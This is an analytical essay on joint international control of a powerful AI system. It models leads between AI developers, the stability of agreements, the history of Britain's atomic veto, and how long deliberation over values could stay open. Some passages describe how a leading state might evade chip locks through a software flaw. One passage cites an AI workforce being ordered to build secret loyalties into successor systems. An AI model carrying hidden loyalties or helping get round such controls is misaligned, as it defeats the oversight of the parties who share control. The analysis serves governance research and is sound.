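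A large training run is hard to hide because it uses many thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity for weeks or months. But a developer that has broken no rule has no reason to hide the run, and the consortium cannot stop it unless an agreement covers the developer's chips.

### The lag behind the leading models

The lag between the leading models and the best models that anyone can download shows how quickly leading abilities become widely available. Epoch AI measured this lag on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best downloadable model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the downloadable model's estimated score has to be strictly higher than the earlier leading model's. An earlier comparison, covering January 2023 to October 2025,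 found a gap of three months.

The true lag may be longer because, as Epoch AI points out, downloadable models tend to do worse on tests their developers have not seen, and leading companies sometimes keep their best models to themselves. On the other hand, Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, after Epoch AI's study period. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gives K3's size as 2.8 trillion weights, by far the largest of any downloadable model. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, but the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Companies choose which benchmarks to publish, so these results deserve less weight than independent ones.

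The gap can also vary widely around its average. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies chips and AI, argues that the gap moves in cycles, in which one company makes an important advance, then others work out what it did and catch up. If this pattern holds, the lead will be longest just after a new kind of advance, when the keyholders know least about the risks and have the most use for the extra time.

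The lag also depends on which companies publish their models. Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases, and Meta has wavered. If both stopped publishing, the public would wait longer for comparable models, but Alibaba and Meta would still have them. The delay would give a consortium some reassurance about terrorists, but not about rival companies or states.

Epoch AI expects computing power to remain the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The American lead could grow if American companies build data centres faster than Chinese ones, or if the leading companies use their own models to speed up research. It could shrink if China makes better chips or obtains more abroad. A consortium should therefore not plan around a lead of exactly four months.

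### Whether a few months are enough

No single control covers all four routes:

| Route | Threshold keys | Limits on outputs | Control of chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying the weights | Strong protection, if no readable copy escapes | Slow the theft | Weak, because a copy runs on few chips |
| Distillation | None once the model is in use | Slow it down | Some, because the student needs training |
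| Recovering the weights from answers | None once the model is in use | Make it harder | Weak |
| Training from scratch | None | None | Strong, if the agreement covers nearly all large clusters |

Supporters of joint control could reply that keeping an ability exclusive for a few months may be enough. Whether it is depends on what the keyholders want to do with the time. Suppose that a new model is very good at finding flaws in widely used software, and that other developers will match it in four months. If the keyholders let software companies use it at once and repairs take three months, most users will be safe before attackers have an equivalent model. But if the keyholders first spend two months arguing over which companies may use it, the repairs will be finished a month too late. They could avoid this delay by agreeing on the rules for defensive use before training ends.

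Four months would not be enough to prepare for a model that made biological weapons much easier to build. Developing, testing and manufacturing new vaccines, or installing better air filtration in public buildings, could take years. Restricting access to one model would still deny attackers the easiest route for a while, but the keyholders would also need a way to slow other developers.

An agreement on chips could provide a longer delay. Suppose that a dangerous model takes ten times as much computing as the agreement lets anyone use without approval, and that better methods cut the required computing to a third each year. Outsiders could then train such a model within the limit after 25 months, or after 15 months if the requirement fell to a sixth each year. If distillation also cut the required computing to a third, those delays would shrink to 13 and 8 months. So even a consortium that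 controls most of the world's chips has a reason to limit access to its model's answers.

To maintain the delay, the keyholders would have to lower the limit as methods improved. If efficiency tripled each year, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 10²⁵ after two years and 10²⁴ after four. Training runs that needed no approval at the start would later need several signatures, and more companies would have a reason to oppose or evade the system.

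## Whether joint control lasts when one keyholder gains a lead

A keyholder who pulls ahead may threaten joint control more than outsiders who catch up do, because that keyholder has more to gain from acting alone and less to fear from the others. A capability lead is decisive when its holder can disregard the other keyholders without fearing their response. Keyholders who expect such a lead may act before anyone has it.

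### Promises that a stronger party will not want to keep

War is costly, so rival states can usually find a deal that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) gave two main reasons why rational states sometimes fight anyway. States hide or exaggerate their strength, so they misjudge what the other side would accept. They also cannot always commit to keeping a deal, which is how Fearon explained preventive war. Powell (2006) argued that the same mechanism explains attacks by states that gain from striking first, and conflicts over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis.

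Suppose two states share an AI project worth 10 units a year for ten years. If they fought over it today, each would have an even chance of taking everything, and each would lose 10 units to the fighting whatever the outcome. Each therefore expects 40 units from fighting, less than the 50 it would get from an equal split.

Next year, however, the first state will have a 95% chance of winning. With 90 units left, it will expect 75.5 from a fight, so it will leave its partner no more than 14.5. Even if it hands over all 10 units this year, the partner gets at most 24.5 in total. The partner does better by fighting now, although both states would have preferred an equal split that lasted. The first state's leaders may sincerely intend to be fair, but they cannot commit themselves or their successors to fairness once they are strong enough to take more.

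The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's explanations for war to the period before one state develops superintelligence, and treats the commitment problem as the more serious. A weaker keyholder in a consortium could act early without starting a war, for example by refusing to sign chip licences or by leaving with what it has learned.

### When a keyholder stays

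A keyholder has reason to stay in the agreement if:

S ≥ qW − (1 − q)L

A keyholder that maximizes expected value stays in joint control as long as q ≤ (S + L) / (W + L), where q is the chance that an attempt to leave succeeds, S is the value of staying, W is the value of winning alone, and L is the loss if the attempt fails. If S is 40, W is 100 and L is 60, the keyholder stays as long as its chance of success is at most 0.625. If a lead makes the keyholder harder to punish and L falls to 20, the limit drops to 0.5.

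A lead usually raises q as well. The table shows how much staying must then be worth, with W fixed at 100:

| Chance of success | Loss if the attempt fails | Least value of staying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 60 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 58 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 76 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 94.5 |

A keyholder with a decisive lead will stay in a joint control agreement only if staying is worth nearly as much to it as winning alone. Few agreements could offer that and still leave much for anyone else.

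The condition can also fail for a weaker keyholder. If the weaker keyholder expects a stronger partner to ignore its interests later, its S might fall from 40 to 10. With W at 100 and L at 60, it would then act if its chance of success were above 44%.

### A model of two powers under a chip agreement

Aarne and Petrie use a similar calculation to ask whether an agreement based on guarantee processors would last. Two major powers each choose between keeping the agreement and secretly breaking it, for example with a forbidden training run. If one detects a violation, it abandons the agreement too, and the two race. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each power and winning the race is worth U. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe that harms both sides, such as a loss of control over AI. The agreement is stable if:

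U × (1 − d) × p < 1

Here d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and p is the chance that the first power to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. Apart from the catastrophe term, this is the earlier condition with L set to zero.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that U might be at most 1.5 and d at least 0.1. A state that valued every extra unit of territory and resources equally would have a U between 2 and 10, while one that mainly wanted to keep what it had would have a U near 1. They base their estimate of d partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction, and they assume that an uncontrolled race would carry a higher risk.

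With these values, the agreement is stable while p is below 0.74. Two evenly matched powers would each have a p of about 0.5 if they detected violations at once, so a cheat would need a considerable head start. But the result depends heavily on how much states want to win:

| Value of winning (U) | Chance of catastrophe (d) | Stable while p is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 5% | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.74 |
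| 2 | 10% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.37 |

In the last row, even an evenly matched power would gain by cheating.

The type of agreement also affects p. If chips only report violations, the other side can respond quickly, which keeps p near 0.5. But both sides would still have many unrestricted chips, so a collapse of the agreement could start a very fast race. Chips that block violations make cheating harder, but a state that bypassed the controls would face rivals who were still bound by them. Its p could be much higher, especially if one software flaw let it unlock many chips at once.

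A state that is already ahead has less reason to join at all. Aarne and Petrie think a state with an 80% chance of winning might still sign. Under their example values it would not, because racing would be worth 1.08 to it, more than the agreement. It would sign if it put the chance of catastrophe at 17% or more, or if concessions from the other side raised the agreement's value above 1.08. For a state with a 95% chance of winning, the agreement would have to be worth 1.28.

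Aarne and Petrie acknowledge several simplifications. States would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI, so losing should be worth more than a catastrophe, which makes cheating more tempting. For instance, if losing were worth 0.3, the limit of 0.74 would fall to 0.68. The model also ends the agreement after any detected violation, whereas real violations range from refusing one inspection to running a secret data centre. The agreement might survive a small violation if the violator accepted more intrusive inspections for a while, but finding one secret data centre would make the other states wonder how many more there were.

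In the model, a high enough chance of catastrophe deters even a state that is certain to win. But the model leaves out an option that matters most when the lead is decisive. As Aarne and Petrie point out, a state far ahead could give up part of its lead to make its own development safer. Suppose that U is 1.5 and that a leader who hurries has a 95% chance of winning and a 35% chance of causing a catastrophe. Racing is worth 0.93, so the leader stays. If slowing down cuts those chances to 90% and 20%, racing is worth 1.08 and the leader leaves. Aarne and Petrie consider this possibility marginal in the cases that interest them most, but it makes fear of catastrophe a poor safeguard when the leader is far enough ahead to slow down.

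### Britain's veto over the atomic bomb

The closest historical case involves allies. Britain had little say in running the Manhattan Project, but from 1943 it had a formal veto over using the atomic bomb. It lost the veto less than four and a half years later.

Britain was at first ahead of the United States in work on the atomic bomb. In 1941 British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible, perhaps within two years. President Roosevelt suggested a joint effort that October, but Prime Minister Churchill did not reply until December, and the two programmes stayed separate. By the summer of 1942 the Americans had overtaken the British. John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill that Britain's early work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain would soon have little to offer in a merger. The Americans then stopped sharing information. A bomb programme in Britain would have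 needed about 20,000 workers and would probably have come too late for the war, so the British tried again for a deal.

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) on 19 August. Each country promised never to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else or share information about it without the other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian would oversee the joint work. In return, Churchill let the American president decide how far Britain could profit from atomic energy after the war. The consent rule was followed in July 1945, when Britain's representative agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan. A British refusal would have been a much harder test of the agreement, because only the United States had bombs.

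Britain lost most of its influence when the war ended. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, by the State Department's atomic energy adviser, Arneson, describes the quarrel that followed. Prime Minister Attlee argued that Britain had given up atomic work at home during the war and was now entitled to help with its own programme. President Truman replied that the "full and effective cooperation" they had promised in November 1945 covered only basic science. In August 1946 he signed the Atomic Energy Act, or McMahon Act, which stopped officials from sharing restricted atomic data even with allies. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1944 to continue full collaboration after the war, but someone had misfiled the American copy of the agreement, and Congress passed the Act without knowing about it.

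Britain still had uranium. Britain and the United States had divided new ore equally since July 1946, and Arneson notes that Britain was accumulating far more than it needed while the American programme ran short. Congress's atomic energy committee learned of the veto in 1947. Senators Vandenberg and Hickenlooper pressed hard for its removal, according to an annex to *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)*.

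The two countries and Canada replaced the agreement on 7 January 1948. Two weeks later the Under Secretary of State explained the result to the committee, in remarks that survive only as a draft, *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* (Lovett, 1948). According to the draft, the British negotiators had arrived with orders not to ship any of their 3,200 tons of uranium. The Americans told them that no Western country could feel secure if uranium shortages held back American bomb production. Britain agreed to give up most of its stockpile, and the United States also got all of the Belgian Congo's production for two years. The new agreement dropped the veto, and Lovett described its terms for sharing information as "heavily loaded in our favor".

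Economic pressure may also have played a part. Hansard (1954), the record of parliamentary debates, includes a question to Churchill about a claim in Vandenberg's published papers that linked the atomic agreement to Marshall Plan aid. Lovett did not mention such a link in his remarks.

In December 1950 Truman told Attlee that he would not consider using the atomic bomb without consulting Britain. Jessup, who was present, recorded that Truman refused to put this in writing because writing down a man's word would not make it any better. The next day American officials drafted a public statement to replace the promise, and they later asked the British to delete the promise from their minutes. The British removed it from the copy they gave the Americans but kept it in their own.

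These events fit Fearon's argument only in part. The United States promised to share a decision, became the only country with the bomb, and then wanted to be released from the promise. The British had seen their position weakening and bargained early, while they still had something to offer. But other causes may have mattered as much as the American lead. The veto was part of a secret wartime deal that Congress had not approved, and Congress might have objected to any foreign veto, even one held by an equal. The agreement was also only a written promise, with no physical control, so it doesn't show how a lock would have fared.

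### How large leads have been, and how one could stay hidden

Keyholders of an AI system may find it harder to tell who is ahead, or by how much, than countries did in 1945, when the United States was known to be the only one with the atomic bomb.

Companies' leads have been short since 2024. The Decoder article *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes which models have led Epoch AI's capabilities index. GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and by July 2026 the lead had changed hands 17 times. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. The second-longest, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

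The lead between states has been much steadier than the lead between companies. Epoch AI found that American developers had made every leading model on the index since 2023, and that Chinese models trailed by 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14. In a consortium of the United States and China, the United States would have stayed ahead throughout, whereas the leading member of a consortium of American companies would have changed every few weeks.

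A seven-month gap also covers more progress than it used to. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose almost twice as fast in the last two years it studied as in the two years before. But no developer's lead has yet looked decisive, and rivals have caught up with every leading model so far.

That could change if AI speeds up AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the feedback loops. Whether progress accelerates depends on how strongly each step in a loop responds to the one before. The paper's rough calculation suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough to make acceleration self-sustaining, though they seem to be strengthening.

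A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still enlarge a lead. Suppose that a 10% improvement in a company's AI speeds up its research enough to produce another 5%, which produces another 2.5%, and so on. These gains add up to about 20%. If each gain were nine-tenths of the one before, they would add up to about 100%. The process would sustain itself only if each gain were at least as large as the one before.

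Cunningham and colleagues also allow for the possibility that AI improves on measures of AI research without becoming much better at other valuable work. A keyholder with a lead this narrow would have less power over the others, at least until it used the research to build a more general system.

Benchmarks of released models would not show a lead that a developer kept secret. Suppose one state's models are seven months ahead, and it uses an unreleased system to do research at three times the normal pace for six months. It makes 18 months of progress while its rivals make six, so its lead grows to 19 months. Rivals who saw only its released models might still estimate the lead at seven months.

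Such secrecy introduces Fearon's other cause of war, private information that each side has reason to misrepresent. The leader has a reason to hide its advantage until nobody can stop it, and a rival has a reason to exaggerate how close behind it is. Keyholders would therefore need to inspect one another's internal models and measure how much those models speed up research. Without inspections, they might discover too late that a partner had broken away, or punish one that had kept its promises.

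### Whether the proposed supports would hold a leader

A leader is less likely to succeed in breaking away if its chips need other keyholders' signatures. If licences last three months, a state that breaks away has up to three months to unlock or replace its chips. Unlocking them one by one would be slow, but a leader in AI may also have the best model for finding a software flaw that unlocks them all. A leader with its own chip factories could prepare replacements before breaking away. The locks could work well against a keyholder a few months ahead, particularly one that buys its chips abroad, but they would probably not stop one with a decisive lead.

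A leader has more to lose by leaving if some of its assets are on other members' territory. In the earlier example, a leader with an S of 40 and an L of 20 left when its chance of success exceeded 0.5. Suppose the other members could seize data centres worth 30 to it. If it lost them whatever happened, W would fall to 70, L would rise to 50, and it would leave only if its chance of success exceeded 0.75. If it could recover them after winning, W would stay at 100 and it would leave above 0.6. A state with a decisive lead would be closer to the second case, because it could retake the data centres or build better ones. The host might also be tempted to seize the data centres even if their owner had done nothing wrong.

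An asset gives a keyholder leverage only if the keyholder can bear the consequences of withholding it during a dispute. Britain's uranium stockpile was valuable to the United States, but Britain depended on American protection and could not easily refuse to share the uranium.

*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on threats of sabotage, which make an attempt to break away less likely to succeed and more damaging if it fails. These threats work best while the leader is still vulnerable. Suppose a rival has an 80% chance of stopping a project today but only a 20% chance a year from now. If it waited six months for proof of a breakaway, its chance might fall to 50%. The rival therefore has a reason to act on weak evidence, while the leader has a reason to hide its work and hurry. Threats might keep a small lead from growing, but at a serious risk of conflict over a false alarm. They might achieve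 nothing against a state with a decisive lead in cyber defence and weapons.

Equal access to the jointly held model can stop a lead from forming. If all the keyholders can use the model for research and defence, none gains an advantage just by controlling it, and each has more reason to stay in the arrangement. The members would also have to share computing power, since a state with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many copies. Access also needs protection from the leader's domestic politics. The McMahon Act, an ordinary US law, cut Britain off from American nuclear information. If several members hosted the model and no single member could withhold the keys for everyday use, one legislature could not end access for everyone else.

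Equal access to an old model is of little use if one keyholder has secretly trained a much better one. Joint control would have to start while the keyholders were fairly evenly matched and cover new models as they developed them. A state already far ahead would have little reason to agree, unless it was unsure of keeping its lead or feared the consequences of a race.

A keyholder can also protect itself by keeping the ability to work alone. The United States resumed close nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1958, after Britain had built its own bombs. A state with its own researchers, chips and training methods could recover if a partner shut it out, so the partner would gain less from excluding it. Weaker members therefore have reason to be wary of joining a single project that does all advanced AI development, because they would give up the ability to continue alone.

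## Whether joint keys can keep value questions open

Even if joint control lasts, the keyholders must still decide what their AI system should ultimately serve. Some philosophers suggest postponing that decision. People would first build powerful AI and use it to make the world safe, then take as long as they need to decide what a good future would be. The plan relies on whoever controls the AI to keep a promise to leave the question open, perhaps for centuries, and joint keys might make that promise harder to break.

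### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill call this period of postponed decision the long reflection. In a passage from *The Precipice* (2020) that *For A Deep Reflection* quotes, Ord imagines that humanity has secured its long-term potential and can take its time to consider which future would be best. It would begin irreversible projects, such as settling other star systems, only after that. Proposed lengths for this period range from centuries to millions of years, according to the forum entry *long reflection*.

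*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which MacAskill gives his reasons. He argues that Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious yet defended slavery, so people today are probably making errors just as bad. He would therefore "punt" the question of what is ultimately right. Humanity might last for billions of years, and a wait of 10,000 years would be only 0.001% of one billion. During the wait, AI systems would offer moral arguments, but people would make the judgements. He thinks it would be reckless to tell AI systems to find out what is right and then do it.

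MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader aim. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he describes a society that is on track for a near-best future without having settled what that future is. Such a society would keep many options open and be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn how it deliberates.

In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson calls the long reflection a "spectacularly bad idea". Goldstein and Salib worry in *Liberalism Forever* (2026) that it would require illiberal bans. An economy growing at 3% a year becomes more than 360 times as large in 200 years, so a society that wanted to spend those years preparing for radical change would first have to block growth. Joint keys on one AI system could not do that, and few people would want them to. A narrower pause seems more practical. Ordinary life and growth would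 continue, but nobody would give the AI system permanent goals.

### Whether anyone would hold the deliberation

The people who control the AI may never hold the deliberation they promised. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, makes a similar point about leaving moral questions to later generations. He argues that if careful, altruistic and open-minded people control the future, they will already have avoided most bad outcomes, and that the greater danger is passing a point of no return before such people have any control.

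Controllers may also avoid arguments they don't want to hear. Goldstein and Salib reply that this usually puts them at a disadvantage, because people who shut themselves off from debate can't spread their own views and may lose out to those who do. That reply is weakest for a group that controls the most powerful AI and has no serious competitors.

Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that any central power strong enough to organise a long reflection would also be strong enough to fix its own values permanently. MacAskill recognises a related problem he calls the lock-in paradox, in which people have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

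Dividing the central power among several keyholders is a partial answer to Hanson. A single controller with a 1% chance each year of losing patience and imposing its own answer would have an 87% chance of doing so within 200 years. If three blocs must all sign, and each has an independent 1% chance each year of a lapse that lasts a year, the chance that all three lapse in the same year at some point in those 200 years is about 0.02%. But if a bloc that loses patience never regains it, there is a 65% chance that all three will have lost patience by the end of that period. Joint keys are therefore much better at stopping an impulsive leader than a gradual change in what all the leaders want.

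Keys also can't make anyone deliberate. A guarantee processor can check that a proposal has three valid signatures and that a hundred years have passed, but it can't detect whether the three governments spent the century debating the question or ignoring it. The blocs could promise to hold hearings for outsiders and then disregard what they heard. They could also give a citizens' assembly its own key, which would make its consent necessary. But if the assembly concluded that the blocs should give up their control, any bloc could refuse.

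### A veto favours the existing rules

Keeping a question open can in effect decide it. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* discusses May's theorem, under which only majority rule meets four conditions for group decisions. One condition is neutrality, which requires the result to reverse if every voter's preference is reversed. A unanimity rule isn't neutral, because if two blocs favour a change and one opposes it, the change fails, and it still fails if all three switch sides.

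Suppose the system's temporary instructions give no weight to animal suffering. If changing them takes all three signatures, one bloc that likes them can keep them in force indefinitely. The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg makes a similar complaint about supermajority rules, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *What if the framers got something critical wrong?* (2023). She suggests long and serious deliberation followed by a simple majority vote, so that the losing side feels satisfied enough to consent.

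The best defence of the veto is that a bloc that refuses a permanent goal today can usually still accept it in ten years, while acceptance can't be undone. This defence is weaker when waiting also does permanent harm, for example if people die of a disease that the system could have cured. It would make sense to let two blocs change temporary instructions and to require all three signatures only for permanent goals.

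### Shifting majorities and deals against outsiders

If two of the three can decide, some pair can always gain by changing how the system's benefits are divided. Suppose that blocs A, B and C divide the benefits by majority vote and start with a third each. A and B can vote to take C's share, leaving them with half each. C can then offer B 60% and keep 40%. A, which now has nothing, can offer C an even split. Under any division, at least one bloc has a share that the other two could vote to take and split.

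McGann's *The Tyranny of the Supermajority* (2004) argues that majority rule nevertheless protects the worst-off minority better than any other system, because it makes an unfavourable outcome easiest to overturn. C may lose today and belong to the majority tomorrow. But this protection depends on a later vote. If A and B use the AI system to make their first division permanent, C never gets the chance to make B a better offer. Requiring all three signatures for permanent decisions prevents this, although it also lets C demand large concessions before signing.

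Unanimity protects only the blocs that hold keys. A, B and C could agree to each take a third of all the resources outside their borders and set the AI system to enforce the deal forever. All three might sign, since each would gain. Goldstein and Salib discuss a related suggestion by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman that groups with different values could bargain, then make the deal credible by building AI with goals that reflect it. They doubt that many groups in a liberal society would want such a strong and lasting commitment when they already have contracts, elections and legislation. Their argument is more reassuring about governments that expect to face voters and rivals than about three blocs that could divide the world among themselves.

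One remedy is to give outsiders a key. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as a single approver. This would make it harder for the large blocs to strike a deal against them, though the blocs might bribe or coerce their representatives. But each extra approver can also block a new safety rule. Publishing every proposed permanent goal years before the vote would help too, if outsiders still had enough power to respond.

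### Whom the keyholders represent

Even honest keyholders may have a weak claim to decide for everyone. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* objects that MacAskill and his movement have claimed the authority to legislate for humanity without its consent. The same objection applies to governments that get keys because they own chips or weapons. If the three blocs contain 40% of the world's people and each government has the support of half its population, a unanimous decision would come from governments that only 20% of humanity supports.

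A veto may also help groups that least need protection. *When Should the Majority Rule?* observes that some limits on majorities protect minorities that already have considerable power. A bloc with a thousand data centres and a poor country with none may both be minorities, but only the bloc is likely to get a key.

A powerful state that has no key can wreck the arrangement, which is a good practical reason to give it one. But this does not justify letting it choose values for other people. The keyholders' claim to make that choice would be stronger if each government needed approval from its own public, perhaps in a referendum, before it signed a permanent goal. The keyholders could also let a more representative body make the proposals and limit themselves to approving or refusing them. Refusal would still be a considerable power, because the existing rules continue until a proposal is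 approved.

### Guarantees about power

Aarne and Petrie discuss two kinds of guarantee that could stop one state's AI from threatening the others. One, a balance-of-power guarantee, would prevent any major state from getting too far ahead. States could limit the computing power used for training, require leading developers to share access to their models, or give each bloc a veto. In the simplest version of the veto, a bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing. A veto that covered only new kinds of training run or larger deployments would be more targeted but harder to build. Aarne and Petrie expect states to use the veto rarely, mainly as leverage to make a leader slow down or share its technology.

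A sovereignty guarantee would let one state pull ahead as long as it did not threaten the others. That state might promise not to develop technology that could defeat the others' nuclear deterrents, or not to deploy powerful new offensive weapons. Leading states would much prefer this guarantee because they would give up less. But checking compliance might eventually mean monitoring a country's entire research system. If an unforeseen weapon became possible later, the weaker states might be too far behind to bargain.

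Both guarantees would help keep value questions open. A balance of power leaves several societies strong enough to reject another's answer, while secure sovereignty lets each continue its own debate. But neither helps people whose government suppresses that debate, and a balance among major states may do little for small ones.

Aarne and Petrie think some people might welcome a veto over all frontier AI development. Such a veto would fit the long reflection well, because a halt to new capabilities would give people more time to deliberate. But existing models would probably keep running, and they could still cause many irreversible changes.

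### Permanent choices through daily use

Suppose three blocs, A, B and C, jointly hold a powerful AI system. Changing its permanent goals requires all three signatures, but any two blocs can approve its daily uses. A and B want to decide the future without C, and they never change the permanent goals.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* offers a test for the choices that matter most. Their effects could easily have been avoided, would last for a meaningful part of civilisation's lifetime, and would change how good the future is likely to be. Translating documents or diagnosing patients will rarely meet this test. Several other ordinary-looking uses might:

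| Daily use | What A and B could make permanent | Why C's veto may not help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI research | A more capable successor with goals that they choose | The veto covers only the old system. |
| Weapons design | Military dominance | C may sign under threat. |
| Government work | Rule by leaders who no longer need human officials | No change to the system's goals is necessary. |
| Public advice and education | A shift in what people in all three blocs believe | C may sign willingly after hearing selected arguments. |
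| Space missions | Control of resources beyond Earth | The claims exist before any vote on goals. |

AI research is the most direct way around C's veto. Forethought describes how a chief executive could order an AI workforce to build secret loyalties into the next generation of systems, which would then build them into the one after. If two signatures were enough to approve the research, A and B could openly make the next generation loyal to themselves. C would still have its veto over the old system, but that system would no longer matter much.

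It is more debatable whether space missions belong in the table. MacAskill warns of a "seizers keepers" rule, under which whoever reaches resources first keeps them indefinitely. Goldstein and Salib reply that trade can redistribute early gains, and that neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today despite huge initial advantages. But trade would help C only if C still had something to sell and A and B allowed open markets. Also, governments could break up Standard Oil, but there might be nobody able to break up a militarily dominant alliance.

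The obvious fix is to require all three signatures for every use in the table. A and B could get around this if two votes were enough to classify a use as routine, so C needs the right to insist on a three-signature vote. If C can insist without limit, it can veto any use. If it can insist only twenty times a year, A and B can split one weapons programme into a hundred small requests, more than C can challenge. Reviewing whole programmes would be safer than reviewing each request separately.

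Some permanent changes don't come from any single programme. Suppose the blocs start with equal computing power, and A and B use the system to improve their industries so that their computing power grows 10% a year relative to C's. C's share falls from 33% to 16% after ten years and 7% after twenty. It never falls by much more than two percentage points in a year, so there may be no decision that C would think worth blocking. The blocs could instead agree at the start that none of them may exceed 40% of the total unless all three sign. A and B would each reach that limit after a little over seven years, when C still had a fifth of the computing power.
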